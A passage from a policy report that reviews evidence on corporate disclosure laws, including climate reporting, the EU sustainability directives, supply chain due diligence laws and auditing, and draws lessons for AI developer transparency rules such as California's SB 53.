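The FCA also found that 92% of companies in the FTSE 350, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, complied with the Task Force's recommendations in their 2025 annual reports, as Seers (2026) reported in *UK regulator abandons mandatory climate disclosures for listed companies*. If that figure rests on companies' own claims, as the 90% did in 2022, it may be weak evidence of quality. One reason companies resisted a duty that nearly all of them were apparently meeting is that the new standards ask for more than the old recommendations. Companies may also want to keep the option to explain in case they need it, even if they rarely use it. Seers reported that the EU had already weakened its own rules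 and that the Trump administration had dropped plans for American ones, so British companies could also argue that a stricter duty would put them at a disadvantage.

### Using a language model to find vague promises

Regulators have read a few dozen reports at a time. Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke trained a language model to read far more. *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments* (2024) presents their analysis of 14,584 annual reports published from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large companies in rich countries.

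The model, ClimateBERT, picks out passages about climate, identifies those that contain a commitment or an action, and sorts these into precise and imprecise ones. A promise to cut emissions from the company's own factories by 40% by 2030 would count as precise, but one to "play our part in the transition" would not. The researchers called the imprecise share "cheap talk", so a report with 20 climate commitments, 15 of them imprecise, would score 75%.

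Joining a voluntary disclosure scheme did not reduce cheap talk. Bingler and colleagues found less of it only at companies that investors had directly pressed for specific commitments. Companies with more cheap talk also tended to have higher emissions and greater reputational risk, according to Altiorem's summary of the paper.

An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, looked at companies that publicly supported the Task Force. It concluded that this support was mostly talk. It also found that companies cherry-picked, mainly reporting climate information that was not material to their business. A bank, for example, might write at length about recycling in its offices and say little about its loans to oil companies.

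These findings cover only the voluntary phase, because the reports end in 2020, just before the British rule took effect. They suggest why regulators wanted to make reporting compulsory, but they can't show whether the rule worked. The model also scores only the wording of a promise. A company could score well for a precise target it had no intention of meeting, or badly because it had put the details in a separate sustainability report. In the FCA's 2022 review, 18% of climate disclosures were outside the annual report.

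The engagement result is also a correlation. Investors choose which companies to press, and those companies may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, the result is consistent with mortgage disclosure, which worked because community groups had leverage over banks. Large shareholders also have leverage over companies that report on climate risk, because they can vote against the directors.

### Did publishing emissions figures change what companies did?

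The best evidence that companies changed their conduct comes from older rules that required only emissions figures. Since 2013, British companies listed on a major stock exchange have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with other European companies that did not have to. Emissions at the British companies fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, with no significant change in gross margins.

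The researchers took their emissions data from the EU's carbon trading system, which required industrial sites to measure their emissions and have the figures independently verified. Companies therefore couldn't have produced the 8% fall just by changing how they calculated the number in their annual reports. The figures for individual sites were already public, but the new rule put a company-wide total in a document that investors read, much as section 1503 did with mine safety citations.

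The 8% estimate has some weaknesses. Britain also introduced a carbon tax on fuel for power stations in 2013, which could explain part of the fall at any power stations in the data. The trading system covers only sites in Europe, so a company that moved production to Asia would appear to have cut its emissions. But the comparison with other European companies rules out causes that affected the whole continent, such as a recession or a change in the EU's carbon price.

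*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) examines a similar American rule. Large industrial plants had to start measuring their emissions in 2010, and the Environmental Protection Agency first published each plant's figures in January 2012. Tomar found that manufacturing plants cut their emissions by 7.9% after publication. The evidence suggests that some of the cuts came about because managers could now compare their plant with similar ones. A manager who learns that a rival makes the same cement while emitting a fifth less carbon knows that a reduction is possible. Managers also seem to have cut emissions because they were concerned about future regulation.

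Plants measured their emissions before the agency published them, which helps to separate the effect of publishing from the effect of measuring. But the programme had collected at most two years of figures before publication, a short baseline. American industry was also switching to cheap natural gas in those years, so the estimate depends on how well the study allows for such trends.

Two studies with results of around 8% are stronger evidence of changed conduct than anything in the reviews of TCFD reports, though they don't prove a general rule. As with mine safety citations, anyone can see when an emissions figure gets worse. A company whose annual emissions rise from 1 million to 1.1 million tonnes has to publish the increase, but it can reprint the same description of its climate committee every year even if the committee has stopped meeting. Managers can also set a target for a figure,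 tie bonuses to it and compare it with competitors' figures.

Companies can calculate figures in different ways, and the FCA found in 2022 that they often gave few details of how they had estimated their Scope 3 emissions. Figures also draw attention to whatever is easiest to measure. Many companies in the FCA's sample gave no climate metrics except emissions, although a property company's greatest climate risk might be flooding.

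No study cited here directly compares the two kinds of disclosure at the same companies. The Task Force wanted to help investors price risk, so its recommendations could succeed without reducing emissions. The evidence for process descriptions may be weak partly because it is hard to observe whether a board is making better decisions.

Several of the ten subjects in California's SB 53, such as how a developer approaches thresholds, safeguards and decisions, resemble the governance and risk management parts of the Task Force's recommendations, where the gap between what companies claimed and what they reported was widest. Developers could also publish figures, such as the share of dangerous requests that get past a model's safeguards in a standard test. But if each company designed its own test, the figures would be difficult to compare.

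## What did the EU learn from compulsory sustainability reporting?

The EU's Non-Financial Reporting Directive of 2014 required large companies to report on their social and environmental record but let them mostly decide how, and reviewers found most of the reports vague. In 2022 the EU replaced it with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which uses long, detailed common standards. Companies published their first reports under those standards in 2025, which makes it possible to see how much the stricter rules improved reporting.

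### What the 2014 directive required

The European Union's *Directive 2014/95/EU* (2014) covered listed companies, banks, insurers and other companies that national governments designated, if they were large and had more than 500 employees. Each member state had to write the directive into its own national law. Companies first had to report in 2018, on the previous financial year. The European Commission (2020) put the number of companies covered at about 6,000. According to a later Commission text on EU Monitor, only about 2,000 were covered before member states extended the law to others.

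Legalblog.ie's *Disclosure of non-financial and diversity information by large companies and groups* explains that companies had to report on four subjects: the environment, social and employee matters, human rights, and corruption and bribery. They had to describe their business model, policies, results, main risks and key indicators. A company with no policy on a subject had to explain why, a form of "comply or explain".

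Each company decided how much to write, because the directive only required information "to the extent necessary for an understanding of" the company's development, performance, position and impact. The European Commission (2020) noted in its summary of a public consultation that the directive neither prescribed a reporting standard nor listed indicators for each industry. The Commission published non-binding guidelines in 2017. Auditors only had to confirm that a statement existed, although member states could require more.

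One steelmaker could comply by publishing its emissions per tonne of steel, and another by writing a page about its environmental values.

### What reviewers found

The Alliance for Corporate Transparency, a coalition of campaigners and researchers, read the reports of 1,000 European companies in 11 sectors for its *2019 Research Report* (2019). It found that 95% had published a non-financial statement, according to ECIIA's *Alliance for Corporate Transparency* (2020).

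The content of the reports was much weaker. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Landmark research on 1000 European companies shows troubling poor quality of reporting* (2020) found that 82.8% of companies reported a human rights policy, but only 25.5% named specific human rights risks they faced and 22.2% gave some information on their due diligence. Just 14.6% reported any actual effects on people. On climate, 13.9% reported whether their targets were in line with the Paris Agreement. Only 13.4% of financial companies gave details of how much they had invested in the most polluting industries.

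The law firm Frank Bold later examined 300 companies in central, eastern and southern Europe, choosing polluting industries and countries that lagged on climate policy. About 30% gave enough detail on climate and about 10% on other environmental issues, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Research finds barriers to supervision* (2022).

Both studies came from people who wanted stricter rules, and the Alliance acknowledged that grading such reports is subjective. But the Commission reached a similar conclusion when it reviewed the law in its *Fitness Check on the EU framework for public reporting by companies* (2021) and argued for replacing it in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The Commission found that companies often left out information that investors and others considered important. Readers also found the reports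 hard to compare and weren't sure they could trust them.

National regulators checked some of the statements each year, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates them, published the totals. In the table, the 2019 figures come from Investment Executive, and those for 2020 and 2021 come from ESMA (2021) and ESMA (2022). The 2022 figures come from IAS Plus' *ESMA publishes report on the activities of corporate reporting enforcers* (2023), and the most recent figures come from ESMA's *Report on 2025 Corporate reporting enforcement and regulatory activities* (2026).

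| Year of the check | Companies examined | Enforcement actions | Actions as a share of companies examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 937 | 95 | 10% |
| 2020 | 737 | 39 | 5% |
| 2021 | 711 | 72 | 10% |
| 2022 | 403 | 100 | 25% |
| 2025 | 367 | 109 | 30% |

The rising share doesn't prove that reports got worse. Regulators choose companies partly by risk, so ESMA warns that its rates don't represent all companies. The 2025 figure also excludes 35 checks that only confirmed a statement existed, while the earlier totals may include such checks.

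In 2025, regulators were still checking some statements under the 2014 directive, and 84% of their actions on these statements concerned the EU Taxonomy, a separate, much more precise set of rules on which business activities count as green. ESMA says this is because the Taxonomy rules specify better what a company must do, while the 2014 directive used broader wording. Regulators would struggle to prove that a company had failed to disclose what was "necessary for an understanding", and California's attorney general may have the same difficulty with SB 53.

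### Companies changed before they had to report

The 2014 directive had an effect even though reports were vague. *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) found that companies covered by the directive increased their corporate social responsibility (CSR) activities, starting before it took effect.

The timing makes sense because the EU passed the directive in 2014 and the first reports covered 2017, so managers had about three years' notice that they would have to describe their policies and results in public. A company with nothing to report had time to start something. As with the American toxic emissions reports, the prospect of publication seems to have been enough to change what companies did.

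Early changes like these can mislead anyone who evaluates a disclosure law. Suppose a company's score for social and environmental activity is 50 in 2014, 58 in 2016 and 60 in 2018. A researcher who compares 2016 with 2018, just before and just after the first report, finds a gain of 2 points, although the company has gained 10 since the law passed in 2014. The same problem would arise with any AI developer that tightened its procedures in 2025 because it expected SB 53.

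The finding has limits. Studies of CSR often rely on ratings from commercial data providers, which are based partly on what companies publish about themselves. A company that starts writing about an old recycling scheme can look as though it has just set one up. Other pressures on companies also grew in those years, notably after the Paris Agreement of 2015, so the estimate depends on how similarly those pressures affected the comparison companies. An increase in CSR activity also doesn't show that harm fell. Still, the study provides evidence of what companies did, which the reviews of statements could not.

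### How the 2022 directive answered each fault

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) attributed the poor reports partly to the market and partly to the law. The new directive changed four things.

Companies could no longer choose which standard to follow and had to use the European Sustainability Reporting Standards. The Commission adopted these in 2023 on the advice of EFRAG, an EU-funded body that drafts reporting standards. Besides general disclosures, the standards cover ten topics: five on the environment, four on groups of people (a company's own workers, workers in its value chain, local communities and consumers) and one on business conduct. They contain more than 1,000 items that a company may have to report.

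The directive also spelled out "double materiality". A topic is material if it affects the company's finances or if the company affects people or the environment through it. A chemical spill that cost a large company little would still count if it ruined a river. The 2014 wording had already implied this by mentioning a company's "impact", but it gave companies no method for deciding which topics were material.

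Auditors now had to check the content. The Commission considered reasonable assurance, the level investors expect for financial accounts, but the directive started with limited assurance. Under limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that it found nothing to suggest a serious error.

Finally, companies would have to attach a digital tag to each item, so that software could pull the same figure from thousands of statements. In 2025, however, listed companies still had to tag only their financial accounts. EFRAG used a generative AI model to read the first sustainability statements and checked samples of its answers by hand.

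### How a company decides what to leave out

Under the standards, a company first decides which of the ten topics are material and can then leave out most of the disclosures on the others. This decision has the most influence on what readers see.

A drinks company has 12 bottling plants, three of them in areas short of water. It starts with its effect on the outside world and scores three aspects of the harm from 1 (none) to 5 (very high):

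- **Scale:** neighbours' wells run low every summer, so it gives a 4.
- **Scope:** the problem affects a few locations, so it gives a 3.
- **Irremediability:** the groundwater would take years to recover, so it gives a 3.

The average is 3.3, and the company has decided that anything above 3 is material. If the harm had not yet happened, the company would also have scored its likelihood.

Next, the company looks at its own finances. It expects water shortages to cost €2 million a year, which is below its threshold of €4 million (1% of its €400 million operating profit), so water isn't financially material. Because water passed the first test, the company still has to report its policies, actions, targets and figures on water, or say that it has none.

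Biodiversity fails both tests because it scores 2 on all three aspects and would cost the company almost nothing. The company must still explain how it assessed biodiversity, but it can leave out the rest of the biodiversity standard. If a company judges climate change immaterial, however, it must explain that conclusion in detail.

The company chose the scoring formula and both thresholds itself. If it had set the first threshold at 3.5, water would have dropped out of the report. Water would also have dropped out if the company had lowered the score for scale from 4 to 2 to account for its water-saving programme, because the average would have fallen to 2.7. The standards don't allow this second change, because a company is supposed to judge the harm before counting its efforts to reduce it.

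Some companies still count remedies when judging their effects. For ESMA's *Materiality matters (!)* (2025), national regulators examined statements from 91 companies in 23 countries and concluded that 72.5% had judged their effects before counting any remedies. The regulators couldn't tell for most of the others, but a few companies stated that they had adjusted their scores for remedies.

The regulators judged that about 60% of companies had adequately explained how they assessed materiality. Close to 80% gave some explanation of their thresholds, but some had copied the scoring steps from EFRAG's guidance without saying how they applied to their own business. Only 54% gave enough information on how they had assessed the topics they left out, and 27% gave none.

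A careful reader can therefore often see that a company left water out of its report, but not whether it had a good reason. The sample was small and unrepresentative. It contained mostly very large companies, which could afford good advice, so the results for smaller companies may well be worse.

### The first two years of statements

EFRAG's *State of Play 2025* (2025) covers 656 of the first statements, and EFRAG's *State of Play 2026* (2026) covers 905 from the second year. Some of these statements came from companies that used the standards voluntarily because their governments had not yet written the directive into national law.

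| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, all statements | 115 pages | 95 pages |
| Average length, the 554 companies in both years | 108 pages | 103 pages |
| Average number of material topics, out of 10 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Companies that reported a climate transition plan | 55% | 69% |

The fall from 115 to 95 pages is mostly due to the second year's sample including more Nordic companies. Companies in both samples shortened their statements by only five pages. In the first year, the shortest statement was about 25 pages and the longest about 440.

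Longer statements did not necessarily cover more. The number of material topics explained only 4% of the variation in length, and company size explained 3%. Country mattered more, with Spanish companies averaging 233 pages in the first year and Nordic ones writing much less. EFRAG suggests that companies copy the style of their own financial accounts and of their neighbours. Its staff read some of the statements and found that the longer ones sometimes just contained more narrative or repetition.

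Companies used their freedom to leave topics out. In the first year, only about 10% judged all ten topics material, and about a quarter chose four or fewer. Nearly all included climate change, their own workforce and business conduct, but about two-thirds left out water, and 70% left out affected communities. About 70% of non-financial companies considered workers in their value chain material, compared with about 35% of financial ones. One possible reason is that a bank has fewer factories in its supply chain than a clothing firm, though it may lend to companies that have many.

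The common standards made the statements somewhat easier to compare. Companies followed the same broad structure and mostly used the same list of topics, so a reader could quickly see which manufacturers considered pollution a material topic. But the disclosures still varied widely in format and content. For example, many companies claimed to have a climate transition plan, but only a few explained all its parts.

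EFRAG helped write the standards, so it was partly judging its own work. It also counted only statements published by 20 April of each year, which left out companies that reported late.

### What auditors and regulators objected to

Auditors approved nearly all the statements from the 91 companies in ESMA's study. Two companies received a qualified opinion, meaning that the auditor found a specific problem serious enough to include in its conclusion. Both had left out significant information, in one case about the company's materiality assessment. In four other cases, the auditor accepted the statement but drew readers' attention to how the company had handled materiality.

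Accountancy Europe's *ESRS sustainability statements* (2025) lists reasons for other qualified opinions. Some companies omitted or misreported emissions from their suppliers and products. Others did not report required figures on the materials they used, or relied on outside data that nobody had verified.

A sustainability statement could receive a clean opinion from an auditor and still contain boilerplate. Auditors had reviewed every statement in ESMA's study, but regulators had doubts about how roughly 40% of the companies explained their materiality assessments.

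Regulators enforced the new standards gently in the first year. In 2025 they examined 263 statements written under the standards and took 60 enforcement actions, a rate of 23%. They asked 55 of those companies to correct the problem in a later statement, and required three to publish a correction and two to reissue their statement. ESMA had announced in June 2025 that supervision would allow for a learning curve, partly because the Commission had proposed cuts to the new rules that February.

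Detailed rules created new ambiguities, as some disputes showed. Companies had to compare the pay of their highest-paid person with that of the median employee. Some used the chief executive's pay even when someone else earned more, probably because a footnote in the standards mentioned the "CEO". One company said it might repair damage from its own business and presented this as a positive effect on the world.

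### Did detail cure the vagueness?

Compulsory reporting helped most where the standards called for a specific fact. In 2019, only 13.9% of companies reported whether their climate targets matched the Paris goals. By the second year of the new standards, 57% reported both near-term and long-term targets compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. The two studies used different samples and definitions, and many companies adopted such targets for other reasons in the meantime. But a fourfold increase is too large to dismiss, and the new standards specifically call for this information.

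In the second year, 85% of companies for which equal treatment was material disclosed discrimination incidents. Companies also reported their gender pay gaps, which averaged 14.3% in favour of men. Readers can compare these figures with next year's.

A specific question can still produce an uninformative answer. In the first year, EFRAG checked 50 statements by hand and found that 78% of the companies answered a question about severe human rights incidents in their own operations, but only 5% of those reported one. Only a third of the 50 answered the same question about workers in their value chain, where abuses are usually harder to find. As with the conflict minerals filings, readers can't tell whether companies that reported no incidents had nothing to report or hadn't looked very hard.

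Companies' descriptions of their practices improved less. In the second year, 81% of the companies that considered supplier relations material mentioned social or environmental criteria for choosing suppliers. Most of these criteria amounted to asking the supplier to sign a code of conduct, and only a minority of companies described corrective plans or dropping suppliers. Companies had measurable targets for an average of 3.3 topics, about half the number they called material.

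The new law produced more facts and much extra text around them. Nobody has measured the exact proportion of each, because no study here grades the same companies' reports under both directives.

Many companies and other respondents to the review of the standards wanted fewer and broader categories. Some requirements were hard to meet with the records companies kept. For example, only 7% of companies that considered supplier relations material reported how quickly they paid small suppliers, and many of the rest explained that their accounting software couldn't separate small suppliers from large ones.

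Investors had long asked for more reliable information, and after the 2019 checks ESMA's then chair, Steven Maijoor, said that this demand was growing and that companies had to do more. But only 6% of companies included an executive summary in the second year, so readers had little help finding the main points of a 100-page statement.

In a sample of 91 companies reviewed by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), 29% had left out at least one target without saying that they had none. ESMA suggested that each company publish a table listing its material effects and risks, with its policies, actions and targets for each, or a note where it had none. Omissions are much easier to notice in such a table than in 100 pages of text.

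## Which other laws punished false or empty statements?

Governments seldom enforced the disclosure laws. For example, no British minister ever took a company to court over a missing slavery statement. Companies paid large sums for false claims about safety and sustainability, but mostly under general laws against misleading investors or customers. France, Germany and the United States also passed laws that go beyond reporting, either by requiring companies to look for harm and act on it or by blocking imports made with forced labour.

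### Penalties for false claims

The Brazilian mining company Vale assured investors in its sustainability reports that all its dams had certificates of stability. In January 2019 its Brumadinho dam collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC (2022) alleged that Vale had known for years that the dam did not meet international safety standards, and had manipulated audits and obtained fraudulent certificates. Over the same period, Vale raised more than $1 billion from investors in American debt markets.

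Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle charges that it had misled investors. This included a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in repaid gains and interest, according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). Vale did not admit wrongdoing, and the SEC agreed not to contest the dismissal of its claims of intentional fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023). The payment was about 0.3% of the $16.7 billion annual profit reported by The Brazilian Report. The settlement did not punish Vale for the deaths.

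DWS, a fund manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, paid twice for overstating how much it considered environmental and social factors when investing. In 2023 it agreed to pay the SEC $19 million, and in April 2025 it accepted a €25 million fine from prosecutors in Frankfurt. The D&O Diary's *Deutsche Bank Asset Management Unit Pays €25M Greenwashing Fine* (2025) traces the allegations to August 2021 and Desiree Fixler, the firm's former sustainability chief. DWS neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, according to Insurance Journal's *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Pays $27 Million in German Greenwashing Case* (2025).

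Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, won penalties against three investment firms that had promised to exclude certain industries. Vanguard's local arm had to pay A$12.9 million because about 74% of its "ethically conscious" bond fund, by value, had never been screened against the relevant criteria (ASIC, 2024). Mercer paid A$11.3 million after selling "Sustainable Plus" options that held 49 companies in industries it had said it would avoid. Active Super, a pension fund, had to pay A$10.5 million after buying investments it claimed to restrict or exclude (ASIC, 2025). For smaller cases, ASIC issued 19 infringement notices between July 2022 and June 2024, worth A$270,360 in total, or about A$14,000 each on average.

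Regulators could prove these claims false because they had evidence to check them against. Vale's dam had collapsed, and anyone with a list of a fund's investments could compare it with the fund's promises.

### A minimal statement as a shield

In 2015 buyers of Fancy Feast cat food sued Nestlé in California. Some of the fish came from waters off Thailand and Indonesia, and both sides accepted that some boats there used forced labour. The buyers argued that consumer protection law required Nestlé to tell them about this. Nestlé replied that it had already made the disclosures that another Californian law required.

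That law, the California Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010, covers retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide revenue above $100 million. They must state on their websites to what extent, if any, they do five things:

- check their supply chains for slavery and trafficking;
- audit their suppliers;
- make direct suppliers certify that their materials comply with the law;
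- hold employees and contractors to internal standards;
- train staff.

A company would most likely comply with the California Transparency in Supply Chains Act even if it reported no efforts in any category, according to *No Duty to Disclose Labor Issues on Product Labels* (Aiken, McHugh and Agnew, 2018). The only remedy for a violation is a court order sought by the state's attorney general (California Corporate & Securities Law, *Court Applies Safe Harbor Doctrine To CA Transparency in Supply Chains Act*, 2016).

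In *Barber v. Nestle* (2015), the US District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the buyers' claims. It held that the 2010 Act created a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets a stated requirement. Legislators had considered how much companies should tell consumers about forced labour and had settled on the five disclosures, so a court could not demand more. The Act, which was meant to inform shoppers, therefore stopped them from suing for better information. Ben-Shahar and Schneider had warned about this kind of protection five years earlier. Mondaq's *Knockout in Round One* called the court's reasoning a "blueprint" for other companies' defence.

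It is still unclear whether the safe harbour exists. Another federal trial court in California doubted it, partly because it would protect large companies but not those with revenue below $100 million. The Ninth Circuit's *Melanie Barber v. Nestle USA, Inc* (2018) upheld Nestlé's victory on a different ground and expressly left the question open.

Companies may not need the safe harbour. In *Hodsdon v. Mars, Inc* (2018), a case about chocolate and child labour, the Ninth Circuit held that a manufacturer that has made no false claim has no duty to disclose such practices on its labels. The 2010 Act still helped Mars a little. The court found that the missing label did customers no substantial injury, noting that they could read about the problem on Mars's website, where the Act had required the company to publish information.

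### Why vague wording is safer

The trial court in *Barber* saw no reason for the safe harbour to cover false statements, so it also examined eight passages that the buyers considered misleading. In one, Nestlé told suppliers that they must under no circumstances use forced labour. The court found that Nestlé was stating what it expected of suppliers and had not claimed that all of them complied. Vale, by contrast, had made a factual claim about every dam it owned, and investigators could check it.

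Suppose a company writes that it audited all 200 of its suppliers last year, but its records show only 140 audits. A regulator can prove that statement false. If the company instead writes that it "takes forced labour extremely seriously", the regulator has almost nothing to disprove. Either sentence may satisfy a disclosure law that requires only a description, so a lawyer checking the draft has good reason to prefer the vaguer one.

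Vague claims still carry some legal risk. Frankfurt prosecutors said that DWS's claims to be a "leader" and to have sustainability as "an integral part of our DNA" did not match reality, according to AFP's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025). But DWS accepted the fine, so the case shows little about how a court would treat similar slogans. A claim to be a leader is also easier to challenge than a cautious sentence about what a company "may consider".

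Companies can also avoid liability by saying nothing. Aligiannis (2026), in *And the record greenwashing penalty goes to…*, advised Australian financial firms to "say less, but say it accurately" and to avoid vague terms. Aligiannis, a lawyer, expects fewer enforcement cases because firms are probably removing green claims that they would have to substantiate, but gives no count of removed claims. A company that must report on a subject can't drop it, however, so general wording may be its safest remaining option.

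Statements under Britain's Modern Slavery Act were vague even though section 54 of the act has no penalty for false ones, so fear of liability can't explain all boilerplate. SB 53 does ban false statements, which gives AI developers a legal reason to avoid specific claims, although its good-faith exemption should weaken that reason.

### France: a plan that judges can examine

A French law of 2017 requires large companies to publish a "vigilance plan" and carry it out effectively. It covers companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide. The plan must map the risks of serious harm to people and the environment. It must also include ways to assess subsidiaries and suppliers, measures to prevent harm, a system for raising alerts, and monitoring. If a plan falls short, courts can order the company to improve it. People harmed because a plan fell short can claim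 damages.

A court first awarded damages under the law nine years after it passed. *The Yves Rocher Judgment*, by Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen, describes how the cosmetics group's Turkish subsidiary dismissed 132 workers, many of them union supporters, in May 2018 after a union started recruiting there. In March 2026 a Paris court found the French parent company at fault because its plans had covered risks at suppliers but left out its own subsidiaries. A 2012 audit had warned the company that Turkish employers tended to obstruct unions.

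The Paris court ruled against Yves Rocher despite its code of conduct and the steps it took after the dismissals. Unlike the American judges in many discrimination cases, the court considered more than the documents and compared the plan with what the company knew.

The damages were small. Six former employees received €8,000 each and their union received €40,000, for a total of €88,000. Two campaign groups also received symbolic damages. Of the original 81 claimants, 72 could not claim because they had accepted a settlement in 2019.

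Critics object to how the court linked the plan to the dismissals. The law requires a direct causal link, but the court came close to presuming that the company could have prevented any serious risk it had failed to identify. The court also treated Yves Rocher's later help for the workers as proof that the company could have acted earlier. A company might conclude that repairing harm will count against it in court.

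In June 2026 the same court ruled against the oil company TotalEnergies. Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) explains that the company's plan omitted its Scope 3 emissions, which come mainly from customers burning its fuel. The court gave the company six months to add them and measures to reduce the risk. TotalEnergies has appealed, but the order applies in the meantime, so a new plan is due around the end of 2026. The company had published six plans before the hearing, according to Hausfeld's *A hot summer for climate due diligence*. A survey of filings would have counted those plans as full compliance.

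The court did not impose an emissions target. Debevoise reads the judgment as a refusal to set one, but Notre Affaire à Tous (2026), one of the claimants, says the court has only suspended its decision on further measures until the new plan is ready. Either way, the immediate sanction for an inadequate plan is an order to write a better one and carry it out.

The court used TotalEnergies' own disclosures to show that the company could manage its Scope 3 emissions. Reports can therefore be valuable evidence when companies also have a duty to act, but companies may respond by disclosing less.

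### Germany: a regulator told to hold back

Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act, in force since January 2023, requires companies to identify and address human rights and environmental risks among their suppliers. It covers about 5,000 companies, according to Grabosch (2026), a legal opinion for a campaign group. A federal agency, BAFA, can fine companies in proportion to their turnover, but the Act doesn't let victims claim damages.

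Mondaq's *German Government Follows Up on Promise to Change German Supply Chain Act* reports that BAFA had not fined anyone by autumn 2025. The German magazine Blätter reported that BAFA had not ordered a company to provide a remedy in any complaint case. But striking truck drivers from Georgia and Uzbekistan received their unpaid wages after BAFA intervened. Researchers have not traced such a direct benefit to workers to any British slavery statement.

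In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to abolish the annual report and nine of the Act's 13 offences (WPK, *Immediate Relief for Companies under the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act*). BAFA immediately stopped reviewing company reports, citing a government directive (BAFA, *Reporting obligation*). The economics ministry also told BAFA to pursue only "serious" violations (Taylor Wessing, *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change*, 2026).

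The German parliament had not voted on the bill by August 2026, so the Act remained law, with little enforcement. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* found that only 38 people were working on supply chain checks, in a department with 101 approved posts.

Abolishing the report would save an estimated €4.1 million, according to KPMG Law's *Supply Chain Act reporting obligation no longer applies, sanctions reduced*. That is only about €800 for each company covered. The larger worry is that companies will avoid poor countries instead of improving conditions there. Germany's goods imports from developing countries fell by 22% in 2023, the Act's first year, according to *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung* from the German economic news service iwd. Prices and demand also changed that year, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the Act.

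Germany must write the EU's own due diligence directive into national law by July 2028. After recent cuts to its scope, the directive applies only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and turnover above €1.5 billion. Grabosch estimates that copying those thresholds would leave about 276 companies covered in Germany.

### US import bans

American customs officers can detain goods they suspect were made with forced labour, whatever the importer has published about its supply chain. They issued two new detention orders against particular goods or producers in 2024, five in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

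The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022, presumes that anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region involves forced labour, and bars it unless the importer can rebut that presumption, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Updates Forced Labor Enforcement Statistics* explains. An importer that can't trace its goods risks losing the shipment. This is stricter than the conflict minerals rule, which lets a company that can't trace its metals say so and carry on selling.

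*CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard* (Miller, 2026) reported that customs had reviewed more than 18,000 shipments worth $3.81 billion by early 2026. These reviews have burdened many companies, although customs can release a shipment afterward. Reuters reported that solar panels made up most of the value of the goods stopped in the Act's early period, and that the delays held up energy projects and led companies to furlough workers.

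Enforcement has been uneven. Customs stopped about 7,325 shipments in the 2025 fiscal year, a record according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026). But CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* found that it stopped only 14 in July 2025. In the last three months of 2025, it flagged goods worth $69 million, about a quarter of the quarterly average since the Act took effect. Such a sudden drop suggests that customs was checking less, though importers may have stopped buying from Xinjiang. Enforcement seemed to revive in June 2026, when customs issued three new detention orders and detailed guidance, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026).

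Some evidence suggests that bans change conduct. Customs relaxed an order against one source of palm oil after concluding that forced labour concerns there had been resolved. But detention figures can't show whether forced labour in Xinjiang has fallen, because producers can sell the same goods in other countries.

### Did duties to act work better than duties to report?

Duties to act have produced more concrete results than slavery statements. Courts awarded compensation to dismissed workers, truck drivers received their wages, and customs held up thousands of shipments. But these are enforcement actions and individual cases, and none shows that abuse became less common overall. Duties to act also cost more than statements, and some of the cost may fall on workers in poor countries if buyers leave.

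Enforcement depends heavily on who can start a case. In France, campaign groups, unions and cities can go to court themselves, so a government can't end enforcement by instructing a regulator. Germany relies on a regulator, BAFA, which cut back its checks on ministers' instructions before parliament had changed the law. But private cases are slow and expensive. The claimants against TotalEnergies first went to court in 2020, spent years arguing over whether judges could hear the case, and now face an appeal.

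## Does independent checking make disclosures more reliable?

An independent check is meant to catch false or empty claims before anyone gets hurt, and Illinois will soon require one for AI developers. How much it catches depends on what the auditor examines and on who chooses and pays the auditor. Vale had outside certificates for its dams before one of the dams collapsed at Brumadinho, and the SEC alleged that the company had obtained some of the certificates by fraud.

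### What an auditor can establish

Suppose an AI developer writes in its framework that it tests every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and that it blocks dangerous answers. An auditor could check three things:

- whether the procedure exists, by reading the testing policy and finding out who is in charge of it;
- whether staff followed it, by looking for the test records and approvals for recent releases;
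- whether it works, by trying to get dangerous answers out of the model.

The last check is the most useful, but it is also the hardest because it requires specialists, access to the model and some agreement on what counts as success. Many audits, including those of conflict minerals reports, go no further than the first two checks.

Auditors usually examine a sample, so they are more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. This is a weakness for catastrophic risks, where even a single lapse may matter. If a developer skipped a required safety test in one of 100 cases, an auditor who checked ten cases at random would have a 10% chance of finding the omission.

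An auditor also needs a standard to judge against, and a statement that the company "may" run a test doesn't provide one. If the company wrote that it "will" run the test and then skipped it, an auditor with access to its records could find out, but an outside reader probably couldn't.

### The Gujarat experiment

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so the auditors have a reason to please them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors.

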